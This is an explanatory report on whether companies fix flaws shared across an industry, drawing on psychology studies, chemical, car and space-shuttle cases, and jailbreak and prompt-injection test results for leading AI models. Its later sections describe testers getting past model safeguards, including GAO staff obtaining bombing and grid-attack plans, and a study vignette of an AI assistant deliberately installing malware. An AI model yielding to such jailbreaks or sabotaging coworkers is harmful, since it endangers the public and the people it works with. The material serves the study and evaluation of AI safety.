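The effect is small but seems to be real. Effron (2022), in *The Moral Repetition Effect*, had already found it in seven experiments with 3,301 people, who judged wrongs they had seen before as less unethical and less deserving of punishment. In two of those experiments that used similar headlines, the drop was about 3 points, twice what the text messages later produced. A separate team, Orchinik, Bhui and Rand (2025), replicated the effect for fake news in *Replicability and generalizability of the repeated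 exposure effect*, finding that people condemned false headlines less after seeing them repeatedly. Their study was a registered report, meaning that a journal reviewed the plan before they collected the data.

In one of Effron's experiments, the effect disappeared when participants were told to base their judgments on reason instead of emotion. A purchasing department that scores suppliers against a written checklist may judge more like those participants than like someone glancing at a phone.

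In all of these experiments people repeatedly saw the same description, whereas news about a shared flaw comes from many outlets in many wordings. Brady and Effron (2025) argue in *Affective and cognitive underpinnings of moral condemnation* that this kind of repetition has two opposite effects. It dulls people's feelings, but people also infer that the wrong has become infamous, which should make them judge it more harshly. The dulling was slightly stronger in two of their experiments. In one, 1,003 British participants read headlines from different news outlets about the same corporate wrongs, and judged those wrongs less harshly than new ones (68.65 versus 70.52). In the other, with 807 people, different social media users appeared to share the same headline, and the ratings were 72.58 for repeated wrongs and 75.67 for new ones.

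When the researchers showed participants that each repeated wrong had drawn over a million negative reactions, people still felt less strongly about the repeated wrongs but no longer judged them more leniently. What people hear about the public's reaction thus seems to matter as much as how often they hear about the wrong. A developer would benefit most from frequent coverage that conveys little outrage.

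None of these experiments varied how many companies had committed the wrong. Repeated news coverage would also soften people's judgment of a flaw that only one company had. The repetition effect therefore supports the claim only if shared flaws get more coverage than unshared ones, which isn't certain. One article with a table of six developers may give readers fewer reminders than a long scandal about one of them. Even readers who have seen a story 16 times still rate how wrong the behavior is at close to 80 out of 100.

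### When one AI's failure counts against the others

Other experiments have tested whether people hold one wrongdoer's behavior against others of its kind, which psychologists call moral spillover. *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025) tested for this in AI. Participants read about a workplace assistant that was either an AI or a human. In one version, the assistant disrupts its coworkers' work by deliberately downloading malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind. In the other, it follows the standard procedure and downloads ordinary software.

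Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely the assistant was to do various immoral things, and how likely others like it were to do them. In the first study, with 720 people, the others were all chatbot assistants or all human personal assistants. In the second, with 684 people, the assistant was named Ezal, and the others were all AIs or all humans. The table shows how much higher the ratings were after the bad act than after the neutral one.

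| | Rise for the assistant itself | Rise for the whole group |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot assistant (group: chatbot assistants) | 1.90 | 1.19 |
| Human assistant (group: human assistants) | 2.63 | 0.82 |
| Ezal as an AI (group: all AIs) | 2.79 | 1.10 |
| Ezal as a human (group: all humans) | 2.88 | 0.10 |

In the second study, ratings of all AIs fell about two-fifths as much as ratings of Ezal when Ezal was an AI, while ratings of humanity barely fell when Ezal was human. This difference between AIs and humans was modest, accounting for about 4% of the variation in ratings that other factors didn't explain. In the first study, the damage didn't spread significantly more to chatbots than to human assistants. Manoli and colleagues suspect that people see personal assistants as a fairly uniform group, as they do AIs, but know from experience that humans vary.

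Longoni and colleagues had earlier found a similar pattern with mistakes instead of misconduct. Manoli and colleagues summarize their 13 experiments, which involved over 3,000 people and looked at errors in government welfare programs. An AI's wrong decision lowered people's opinion of other AIs with similar responsibilities more than a human's wrong decision lowered their opinion of other humans. The researchers named this algorithmic transference and explained it by people's belief that algorithms are more alike than people are. That belief is partly correct for models that share training data and architecture.

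Spillover sometimes happens between ordinary brands too. Three experiments in *When Will a Brand Scandal Spillover and How Should Competitors Respond?* (Roehm and Tybout, 2006) identified conditions under which a scandal at one brand damages beliefs about competing brands and the whole product category. Data on car recalls suggest that spillover also reduces sales. According to the American Marketing Association's *brands may suffer impact from rivals bad press* (2017), a 1% rise in concerns about a rival nameplate (the name a car sells under) cost a company $3.8 million a month in revenue. The effect was most likely for dominant brands and brands from the same country, which describes several leading AI developers. The researchers also warned that advertising an apology can draw more attention to the crisis.

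These findings are about beliefs and sales, and Manoli and colleagues asked about the character of AIs, not the companies that make them. People may judge an AI and its developer separately. In an earlier experiment with 513 people, Stuart and Kneer found that participants blamed an AI less for a harmful outcome than they blamed a human or a corporation that had made the same decision. If people look for someone else to hold responsible, they may blame the AI's developer, but the story about Ezal doesn't mention one.

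### Softer blame, spread more widely

News of a common wrong makes people more forgiving in some experiments and more suspicious in others, but the experiments measured different things. Those on repetition and commonness measured how bad people thought an act was, and those on spillover measured whom they thought it reflected on. Both results can hold, because a person can think slightly less badly of an act while holding it against more companies.

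Suppose, in an invented example, that the March report leads people to condemn one developer at 81 out of 100, and the April report leads them to condemn all six at 79. People now judge the first developer 2 points less harshly, but they condemn the industry as a whole far more. If the first developer worries about its own score, it will feel slightly better. If it worries about losing customers to its rivals, it will feel much better, because people now condemn the rivals too. It will feel worse only if it worries about people giving up on AI.

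The effect sizes can't show whether spillover or repetition matters more. Ezal's misconduct moved opinions of all AIs by about a sixth of the scale, and 15 days of text messages moved moral judgments by about a seventieth. But the spillover studies compared a bad act with no bad act, while the repetition studies compared a bad act people knew well with one that was new to them, which is bound to give a smaller difference.

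Spillover also means that buyers partly attribute a flaw to rivals before anyone tests them. In the earlier five-developer example, one developer's 10% failure rate became public while buyers still assumed a rate of 2% for the others. If two-fifths of the bad news carried over to the others, as it did from Ezal to all AIs, buyers would assume a rate of 5.2% for them, and the developer would lose 48 from the comparison instead of 80. Nobody has shown that failure rates spill over in this proportion, but the direction seems plausible. The March report would then hurt the developer less than the claim implies, and the April report would help it less.

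Leniency towards a shared failure may also end abruptly once one company is punished for it. *The effects of observing punishment on consumers' decisions to punish other companies* studies crises in which several companies in an industry are accused of similar misconduct. When consumers saw one of the companies punished, they became more willing to punish the others, because the punishment made them surer that the companies were at fault. If AI customers react the same way, a single fine or canceled contract could lead them to punish every developer that has the flaw instead of excusing it as common.

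### Customers, investors and regulators

Most of these results come from members of the public who judged stories on a screen, often for a few dollars and with nothing at stake. Deutchman and colleagues warn that people may not do what they say they would. The car data are the main exception, and event studies of share prices also provide evidence from outside the laboratory.

A large customer's decision about a flawed model depends on things that no vignette included, such as the length of its contract, the cost of moving its software to another supplier, and whether its lawyers think it could be liable. Several people usually make the decision together over weeks or months, and they may have tested the models themselves. These considerations would probably outweigh a shift of 1.5 points in how unethical something seems. The buyers' beliefs about what other companies will tolerate could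 matter more than that shift.

Investors can care about a flaw without thinking it is wrong. They can sell a developer's shares because they expect lawsuits, or buy them because they expect customers to stay, and a rating of how unethical the developer's conduct seems predicts neither. An investor who owns shares in several AI developers might care more about damage to the whole industry than about which developer is hurt most.

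Regulators work under laws that specify what to consider, and they usually have to give reasons for their decisions. These requirements resemble the instruction to rely on reason, which removed the repetition effect in Effron's experiment. Having an audience doesn't seem to remove it. When Brady and Effron asked some participants to imagine that their ratings would appear on social media, those participants were at least as lenient towards repeated wrongs as those who expected privacy.

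## Failures shared by whole industries before AI

Older industries provide better evidence than experiments do about whether companies fix a failure they share, because some have long records of accidents, pollution, sales and share prices.

### What one chemical company's accident cost the others

In December 1984, toxic gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The company's chairman, Warren Anderson, said, "This is not a Carbide issue. This is an industry issue." He had an obvious motive for saying so, but other chemical companies came to agree. A vice president of Dow Chemical later recalled that Bhopal made everyone realize that a company with a perfect record would still suffer if another company had an accident.

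Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008), tested this using share prices. They collected 92 industrial accidents between 1980 and 2000 that had injured or killed someone, excluding Bhopal itself as too extreme, and measured how the shares of other companies with chemical operations moved over the next five days. To remove the effect of the wider market, they used about a year of earlier trading to estimate how each company's shares normally moved with it. For example, if a company's shares normally match the market's moves but fall 0.1% while the market gains 1%, they have done 1.1 percentage points worse than investors would have expected.

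Before Bhopal, an accident lowered the share prices of other companies in the same branch of the chemical industry by about 0.3% on average. In the five years after Bhopal, the average drop was about 1.1%. From 1990, once the industry had set up a joint safety and environmental program called Responsible Care, the drop was negligible. Over the whole period, the companies that had the accidents lost an average of 1.01%, about as much as other companies in their branch lost per accident in the five years after Bhopal.

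The figure from before Bhopal is the least reliable, because only 4% of the observations come from those years. Barnett and King also tested whether investors had forgotten Bhopal by the 1990s, and found that the time since the disaster didn't explain the results. But other things had changed. From 1987, for example, American factories had to report their toxic releases to the government, which may have helped investors tell one company from another.

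These losses are evidence against the premise that no other pressure replaces individual blame, since companies that had done nothing wrong lost money. But much of the pressure fell on companies that could not have prevented the accident. Suppose an accident costs the company responsible 1% of its value and costs each of 20 rivals of the same size 1.1%. Together they lose 23% of one company's value, and the company that could have prevented the accident bears only 1 of those 23 points. This is the same free-riding problem as in the five-developer example.

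### A better reputation without faster cleanup

The chemical companies responded through their trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of the public that viewed the industry favorably had fallen from 30% to 14%, and in industry polls, only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished between chemical companies. Trade associations have imposed environmental codes on their members only in industries that the public distrusts, according to Jennifer Nash, who has studied such codes.

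Every member of the association had to adopt Responsible Care, which contained more than 100 management practices. Members gave thousands of plant tours, and the association spent millions on advertising. The program's codes required companies to keep reducing their waste but didn't specify by how much. Each company assessed its own progress, and no outsider had to check it. By 2000, the association had not expelled a member for falling short.

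In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether members cleaned up faster than other chemical companies. They used the toxic releases that 3,606 factories reported between 1987 and 1996, and weighted each chemical by how dangerous it was, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of rubbing alcohol. They then compared each factory's releases with the amount they expected from a factory of the same size and line of business.

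Members did not improve faster than non-members. In the simpler analyses they improved more slowly, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted releases by nearly half, so the problem was fixable. After 1990 the non-members improved faster than before, while the members continued at about their old pace. King and Lenox suggest that the program may have turned outsiders' attention to the companies that hadn't joined.

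The program also attracted companies that were dirtier than others in their industry. King and Lenox describe how a common code can work as a "smoke screen". Without one, companies would respond to public pressure differently, which would help outsiders work out which companies were serious. When they all sign the same code, outsiders lose that clue. Outsiders can still compare how AI developers respond to a flaw they all share, but a weak joint safety pledge could remove that comparison too.

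Andrew King, who worked on both studies, combined their results in the Tuck School of Business' *Self-Regulation vs. Risky Business*. He said Responsible Care succeeded financially, because an accident at one company no longer dragged down the others' shares. But it had neither attracted more responsible companies nor made its members perform better, and he worried that programs like it would gain "undue credence" with regulators and others. The industry seems to have repaired much of its shared reputation without its members cutting their pollution any faster.

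The two studies measured different problems, which leaves a gap in this conclusion. Barnett and King looked at how investors reacted to accidents, while King and Lenox looked at everyday pollution. Responsible Care also had codes on plant safety and emergency planning, and neither study tested whether members had fewer accidents. If members did, investors may have been right to worry less. Members may also have reported their pollution more fully than nonmembers in 1990, which would make them look dirtier than they were.

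Barnett and King's own explanation is that members became better at communicating. Before the program, an accident at a member of the trade association hurt other companies' shares by about 0.8 percentage points more than an accident elsewhere. Afterwards, the difference disappeared. Non-members benefited just as much as members, which suggests that investors had become less alarmed by accidents at member companies, rather than coming to see members as safer. A city manager who toured an Exxon plant said he had lost his earlier fears because the company had been open about its precautions. But Barnett and King didn't measure how much companies told the public, so their explanation remains a plausible guess.

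Industry-wide distrust thus created pressure, but companies could relieve it by reassuring people. AI developers could do the same by publishing long safety documents and responding promptly to incidents, whether or not their models' failure rates fell. The best protection is for outsiders to keep measuring those rates.

In the chemical industry, outside measurement eventually had some effect. Barnett and King report that Responsible Care changed its leadership partly because studies suggested it hadn't reduced pollution, and that the new leaders reportedly disciplined some members. When the Duke Chronicle covered the research in *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), 18 years after Bhopal, an industry representative replied that the old codes were gone and that a new, mandatory security program included third-party checks.

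Other industries have policed themselves better when somebody could punish a member. After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, American nuclear companies set up an institute to inspect one another's plants. King and Lenox note that the institute twice passed its findings to the government regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case. There were also fewer nuclear companies than chemical companies, and regulation limited how much they competed. Yue and Ingram's *Industry Self-Regulation as a Solution to the Reputation Commons Problem* uses the New York Clearing House as its example of success. This association of banks could inspect, penalize and expel its members. It made them more prudent and reduced the spread of distrust during banking panics. Leading AI developers are few, like the nuclear companies, but they compete much harder.

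### Flaws in every car

For decades, American cars had hard dashboards and rigid steering columns that could kill a driver in an otherwise survivable crash. In 1956 Ford tried to stand out by promoting safety features, including optional seat belts and padded dashboards. Chevrolet outsold it that year, and car executives concluded that safety doesn't sell. That conclusion was doubtful, since many buyers paid extra for the padding and Chevrolet had other advantages. But the episode shows how a shared flaw can last even when a company is free to fix it and advertise the fix, if its rivals decide that customers don't care.

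Most of Ralph Nader's *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965) is about dangers common to all makes of car, though the book is best known for its attack on the Chevrolet Corvair. About 50,000 Americans a year were dying on the roads, and the car industry mostly blamed drivers. Nader argued that companies could design cars to protect people when drivers made mistakes. In September 1966 Congress passed a law that let the federal government set safety standards for every new car. Early standards covered seat belts and steering columns that give way when a driver hits them.

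The 1966 US car safety law is a good example of a shared flaw leading to a rule for everyone. If only the Corvair had been dangerous, a recall or a few lawsuits might have been enough. Still, one company's misconduct helped the law pass. General Motors had hired private detectives to investigate the safety critic Ralph Nader, and its president had to apologize before a Senate subcommittee in March 1966. It is hard to say how quickly Congress would have acted without that scandal. Engineers had known about the dangers for years, and the fact that carmakers shared them had done little to get them fixed.

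The Ford Pinto, which went on sale in 1970, had a fuel tank behind the rear axle that could rupture and catch fire when the car was hit from behind. Ford argued in its defense that the Pinto was about as safe as other small cars of its time, many of which also had the tank there. The law professor Gary Schwartz largely agreed in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991), concluding that the Pinto's overall death rate was ordinary for a small car, although its record on fires after rear-end crashes was worse.

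The defense had mixed results. In 1978 a California jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages to a teenager badly burned in a Pinto fire, but the judge cut the award to $3.5 million. Ford recalled 1.5 million cars the same year, under pressure from the federal safety agency. In 1980 an Indiana jury acquitted Ford of reckless homicide over three deaths, but possibly for reasons unrelated to rival cars.

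The California jury had heard that Ford's own crash tests revealed the weakness before the car went on sale, and that parts costing a few dollars per car would have reduced the danger. It could therefore judge Ford by what the company knew and could have done, without comparing it to other carmakers. Courts treat industry custom as evidence of reasonable care, but not as conclusive evidence. An AI developer that tested for a shared flaw and left out a cheap remedy would be open to the same criticism. A developer would be easier to defend if nobody had a remedy.

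Newspapers and magazines had also made the Pinto a symbol of corporate callousness, so most people never learned how it compared with other small cars. A company gets little benefit from sharing a flaw with its competitors if the public associates the flaw only with that company.

### Breaking the rules together

The German carmakers BMW, Daimler and Volkswagen arranged to share a flaw by agreeing to limit how well their diesel cars cleaned their exhaust. In July 2021 they settled with the European Commission over the agreement for a total of 875 million euros. Alé-Chilet, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Colluding Against Environmental Regulation*, describe the case as the first in which the Commission punished a cartel for cooperating on technical development.

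The technology sprays a fluid into the exhaust to turn nitrogen oxides, which are poisonous, into nitrogen and water. Using more fluid makes the exhaust cleaner but requires a larger tank, and the companies didn't want drivers to have to refill it more than once a year. From 2006 their engineers discussed how to keep the tanks small. In the 2024 version of their paper, Alé-Chilet and colleagues estimate that the average tank held 16 liters and needed to hold another 13 for the car to meet the legal emissions limit. They estimate that the extra capacity would have cost about 550 euros per car, and that the lost trunk space would have made the car worth 231 euros less to its buyer. In road tests of cars across the industry, more than 70% of diesels broke the limit, and the average diesel emitted three times the legal amount.

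At first it seems odd that a company would want its rivals to cheat too. A company that cheats while the others comply has a cheaper car with a bigger trunk, and takes customers from them. If they all cheat, it loses that advantage. So if a company prefers to cheat with the others, it must expect a smaller penalty that way, and the difference must be at least as large as the profit it gives up:

$$\text{penalty}_{\text{alone}}-\text{penalty}_{\text{together}}\;\ge\;\text{profit}_{\text{alone}}-\text{profit}_{\text{together}}.$$

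Suppose a company would earn 100 million euros by cheating alone but only 70 million by cheating together with others. If it chooses to cheat together, it must expect this to reduce its penalty by at least 30 million. Applying this reasoning to car sales from 2007 to 2018, Alé-Chilet and colleagues estimate that acting together reduced the three companies' expected penalties by at least 69 to 345 million euros, depending on what the companies would have done otherwise. These penalties include fines, legal costs and damage to reputation.

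They suggest several reasons for the reduction. Companies caught together share the blame, which would spread an estimated 22% to 43% of the damage to reputation. A rival that is also cheating is less likely to report anyone. A small tank looks less suspicious if other cars have small tanks too. The German government might also hesitate to punish an industry that employs 11% of the country's manufacturing workers, as governments hesitated to close banks when many were weak.

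Of these cases, this one most closely matches the claim that a shared flaw lowers the pressure to fix it. The companies had a remedy, knew what it would cost, and chose not to use it. In one version of the estimates, every carmaker would have complied with the limit if these three hadn't colluded, while in another, the industry would have broken it anyway and the collusion only made the violation worse.

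But the calculation infers the companies' expectations from their behavior, so it is reliable only if they weighed profits against penalties sensibly. It also concerns a secret, and once independent testers publish a flaw in every AI model, developers can no longer protect one another by keeping quiet or by making the flaw look normal to an uninformed regulator. They can still share the blame and hope that the government won't punish all of them.

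Sharing the blame may also have protected the carmakers less than they expected. In September 2015, US regulators announced that Volkswagen had installed software that detected emissions tests and cleaned the exhaust properly only during them. Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues (2023), in *Firms and Collective Reputation*, estimate that the scandal lowered the value buyers put on other German makers' cars by an average of $2,057 and cut those makers' annual sales by 34.6%. Buyers were acting on a suspicion about German cars in general, which later proved partly right when news broke in 2017 that Volkswagen had been cooperating with BMW and Daimler.

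Those losses are far larger than the 1.1% fall that chemical accidents caused in rivals' share prices, although sales and share prices aren't directly comparable. Someone who no longer trusted a BMW could buy a Lexus instead. A customer who loses trust in every leading AI developer has to use AI less or go without, which many would find harder. A flaw that all of them share could therefore well reduce sales by less.

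### Drift inside one organization

Unlike the carmakers, who knew what they were doing, the people in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Diane Vaughan's account of the Challenger disaster, sincerely believed they were being safe. The space shuttle's booster rockets had rubber seals called O-rings in their joints, and hot gas was not supposed to damage them. In 1981, after the second shuttle flight, engineers found that it had. They studied the damage, decided that the remaining margin was enough, and recorded the risk as acceptable. When they found more damage after later flights, they went through much the same steps each time, and they came to expect damage that the design was not supposed to allow.

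The night before the space shuttle Challenger launched in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, warned that the booster seals might fail in the forecast cold. Managers overruled them. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven astronauts.

Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* that AI developers are at risk of the same kind of drift. They identify four mechanisms in the Challenger disaster, Three Mile Island and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, and look for each at AI companies.

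| Mechanism | Earlier disaster | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | NASA was behind schedule, and engineers had to prove that a launch was unsafe in order to stop it | Competing developers treat a test that might delay a release as an obstacle |
| False assurance from past success | Every shuttle that came back with damaged seals made the next launch easier to approve | Every model released without a catastrophe makes it harder to argue for stricter tests of the next |
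| Structural secrecy (the way an organization divides its work keeps warnings from the people who could act) | Operators at Three Mile Island dealt with small faults informally, so nobody with authority saw the pattern | Safety researchers' concerns may never reach the people who decide on a release |
| Erosion of independent oversight | Boeing employees did much of the safety certification that the US aviation regulator was supposed to oversee | Developers write, carry out and enforce their own safety policies |

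According to Barkett and colleagues, companies can complete every safety check and still drift, because the drift happens through those checks. A test can even make things worse if nobody has the authority to act on its results, because it makes the release look more careful than it was.

However, all three disasters involved drift inside a single organization, so they can't show whether a company drifts faster when it knows its rivals have the same flaw. No competitor was flying shuttles with the same O-rings. Airbus put Boeing under commercial pressure, but Airbus planes didn't have the software that brought down the 737 MAX.

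Three Mile Island comes closest to a shared flaw, though in a way that Barkett and colleagues don't discuss. In 1977 a valve of the same type had stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, and the operators there had also misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. An engineer at the manufacturer urged the company to warn its other customers, but the warning hadn't gone out when the same thing happened at Three Mile Island 18 months later. The trouble was that too few people knew the plants shared a weakness. Publishing shared flaws can prevent accidents of this kind, whatever its effect on reputations.

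Barkett and colleagues suggest one way drift could spread between companies. A new technology has no mature standard to judge anyone against, they write, so whatever the industry does becomes the baseline. An AI developer could then find the same flaw in its own model and its rivals' models and conclude that nothing is unusual. This is plausible, but their paper doesn't test it.

They acknowledge other limits. They chose disasters that investigators had documented thoroughly, which shows how drift can work but not how often it ends badly. The full record of a drift exists only after the failure, so they can't prove that one is under way at AI companies now. Engineers could inspect and measure a damaged O-ring, but it is often unclear whether an AI model's odd behavior is a warning or normal. AI developers also talk about these dangers far more than NASA or Boeing did at a similar stage. And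 the paper sometimes treats competition between companies and between countries as the same thing, although the incentives differ.

The hardest problem is that a company may relax a safety rule because it has learned that the rule was unnecessary. Barkett and colleagues propose checking when AI developers revise their published safety policies. Changes that follow new evidence about safety are probably learning, while rules that get looser after a competitor releases a new model look more like drift.

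## Jailbreaks and prompt injection: test results over time

Researchers have known since 2023 that jailbreaks and prompt injection work on every leading company's models, and they have tested both many times. The results now cover enough time to show whether developers fix a flaw once everyone knows they all share it.

### One attack on three companies' models

People began tricking ChatGPT into breaking its rules as soon as it came out in late 2022, but each trick could be seen as a flaw only in OpenAI's model. In July 2023, Zou, Wang and colleagues showed in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* that a single attack could work on several companies' models. They developed it on small models that anyone can download, then tried it on commercial models whose inner workings they couldn't see. It got harmful answers about 87% of the time from OpenAI's GPT-3.5,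 66% from Google's PaLM 2, 50% from GPT-4, and 2% from Anthropic's Claude 2.

The first public evidence showed that every developer had the flaw, but it also gave customers some reason to prefer one developer to another. The worst model failed about 40 times as often as the best, Claude 2, which failed about 2% of the time. That difference was not a very good reason to choose Claude 2, because the 2% applied only to this attack and others worked better on it.

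### From ten minutes to seven hours

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has studied more than 30 leading models since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It has found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it tested. The time this took increased between two leading models released six months apart. An expert jailbroke the first in 10 minutes using a weakness that was already public. For the second, an expert needed more than seven hours and had to invent a new attack. Both tests involved trying to get help with biological weapons.

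This 40-fold improvement can't be generalized to the whole industry, because the institute doesn't name the two models or say whether the same company made them, and it found that some very recent models were still vulnerable to basic jailbreaks. Progress also varied by topic. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) puts the time needed at five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Developers had shared the flaw for equally long in both areas, but had made it much harder to exploit only for biological misuse.

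The UK AI Security Institute thinks some models resist attacks better than others mostly because their developers put more effort into defenses. A model's general ability explained only about 10% of the variation, so developers can't rely on greater ability to make models resistant. The institute also notes that some kinds of dangerous request have few innocent uses, so developers can block them without inconveniencing many customers.

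This evidence counts against the claim that a shared flaw stops being worth fixing, because some developers clearly did a lot of work on this one. It also counts against the idea that publicity is enough to get a flaw fixed. Everyone knew that jailbreaks worked on all kinds of requests, yet developers concentrated on the few kinds that most worried governments and that developers could block with the least downside for themselves.

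Specialists can still break the better-defended models. In 2026 the institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request in its test, according to the news site The Decoder. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version. The institute also found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of pre-launch testing of the next model, GPT-5.6, according to the security company Penligent, which cites OpenAI's safety document for that model. OpenAI blocked those attacks, but the institute expected more testing to reveal similar ones.

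### What it costs to break each model

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, July 2026) compared four companies' models by running the same attacks on all of them. The leaderboard belongs to FAR.AI, the non-profit that Adam Gleave runs. Its testers combined 67 techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, into 1,500 attacks, 1,000 of them at random and 500 with expert guidance. They counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five areas: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks.

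| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

The cost is the average amount an attacker would spend trying random combinations until one was universal. Grok 4.5 had 63 successes in 1,000, so finding one would take about 16 tries. Gemini 3.1 Pro had 18, so it would take about 56. All 1,000 attempts failed on the other two models, but a later one could still succeed, so Timm and colleagues estimated the least an attacker would probably have to spend. These figures measure how hard it is to find an attack with FAR.AI's tools and aren't market prices. The amounts depend on the method of calculation,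 but the ranking stays the same.

By this measure, the strongest models cost at least 240 times as much to break as the weakest. The same tests had found no universal jailbreaks for the two leaders' previous versions, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Experts found 10 universal jailbreaks for biological weapons in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5, but the newer model did about as badly or worse in the other four areas.

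GPT-5.6 Sol passed this test even though the UK institute had broken GPT-5.6 in every round. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies, while the institute's specialists could spend hours refining theirs. OpenAI had also blocked the attacks that the institute reported. A zero on the leaderboard therefore means that a model resists well-known attacks that take little effort, which is useful to know but doesn't show that the model is secure.

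A separate test, *aiXamine* (2026), does include an adaptive attack. It scores older and newer models on the same scale, on which a model that resists every attempt gets 100.

| Developer | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5: 41 | Claude 4.5: 96 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o: 5 | GPT-5: 75 |
| SpaceXAI | Grok 3: 0 | Grok 4.1: 38 |
| Google | (none listed) | Gemini 3: 20 |

All three developers with an older model for comparison improved, though by very different amounts. The two companies that led FAR.AI's leaderboard were ahead here too. One of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models beat them all with a score of 99, but anyone can download that model, and the UK institute warns that stripping the safeguards from a downloaded model takes few resources.

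These results help answer the earlier question of whether developers can't fix a flaw or just don't. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), every weakness the tests found belongs to a known type with a known defense, and other developers already use those defenses in their products. The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* recounts that Gleave was fairly pessimistic about defending models until recently, which makes his organization's optimism more convincing. If FAR.AI is right, Google and SpaceXAI can't excuse these particular failures by saying that nobody knows how to prevent them. They could still say that the defenses take time to build, since the best ones took more than a year of steady investment, or that the defenses would block too many harmless requests. The tests didn't measure how often harmless requests were blocked.

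### Four chatbots and four letters

*Artificial Intelligence*, from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, describes a very different test, run in spring 2026. GAO staff secretly tried to get attack plans from the four most used AI platforms (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok). Two of the platforms helped plan a bombing and the other two helped plan an attack on the electrical grid, each in less than 12 hours. The safeguards reacted in every case, for instance by refusing or by suspending an account, but the staff got around them with common techniques. GAO then confirmed through experts and its own research that the plans were feasible. The information wasn't new, but the platforms had put it together in hours instead of weeks or months.

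The public summary, released in November 2026, identifies the platforms only by letters, A to D, that GAO assigned at random, so readers learn that all four failed but not which one failed in which way. Even with the names, readers could compare little, because GAO ran one test on each platform and used different scenarios. Company officials generally responded that they would keep improving safety, according to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026). A company can easily say this when all its rivals are saying it too.

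GAO tested whether a determined person could succeed at all, and a test like that tends to make models look alike. Some figures from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* show why. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models and runs public contests in attacking them, estimates the chance that a single attempt gets help with chemical weapons. In November 2026 it was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If an attacker makes $n$ independent attempts, each with a chance $p$ of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is

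$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

After 50 attempts, the attacker has a 51% chance of having broken the OpenAI model and a 95% chance of having broken the Google one. After 200 attempts, the chances are 94% and almost 100%. Real attempts aren't independent, because attackers learn from their failures, but a tester who keeps going long enough will still report that both models failed. The report then won't show that each attempt was four times as likely to succeed against the Google model.

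### When a shared flaw hides the differences

The argument that sharing a flaw lowers the pressure to fix it holds only if the public can't compare developers. The jailbreak results suggest that whether it can depends largely on what testers publish. The UK institute says that it doesn't aim to compare specific developers, and GAO identified models by letters instead of names. Both told the public that every model they tested could be broken, but not which was worst. FAR.AI and Gray Swan named the models, and their results showed large differences between them.

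Leaving the names out is defensible, because a ranking shows attackers which model to try first and a government tester may need companies' cooperation to get early access. But it also protects the worst developer from pressure to fix the flaw, as the claim describes.

Headlines can obscure differences between models even when the data contain a comparison. On July 27, 2026, *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) reported that attacks in tests by the technology company Cisco succeeded up to 88% of the time. The headline and the figure are both true, but the headline suggests that the choice of model hardly matters, while "up to 88%" suggests that it might matter a great deal. Two days later, FAR.AI announced its hundredfold spread.

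Developers' jailbreak results are getting easier to compare. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) describes a common scale for jailbreak severity, which the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, proposed in November 2026. Developers have so far graded jailbreaks by their own rules, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that one company's top-severity finding might barely interest another. In December, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a public index meant partly to help buyers choose a model. Models earn credit both for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones, so a model can't top the index by refusing everything.

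Buyers may not reward the developers whose models best resist jailbreaks, because when someone jailbreaks a chatbot to plan an attack, the victims usually aren't the developer's customers. A company that uses AI to write its invoices loses nothing directly if the same model helps a stranger build a bomb, and it may dislike a cautious model that refuses too much. This is the case in the earlier five-developer example where beating rivals earns nothing, so publishing the differences between developers does little to preserve the incentive to fix the flaw. Pressure to be better than average on jailbreaks may therefore have to come more from governments than from the market.

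One developer's fix also protects the public less than the rankings suggest. An attacker whom Claude refuses can try Grok, which is why FAR.AI calls frontier AI "only as safe as its weakest model" in its announcement. The differences between models matter for deciding whom to blame, but an attacker who can choose any model mostly cares about the weakest ones.

### A flaw that may never be fully fixed

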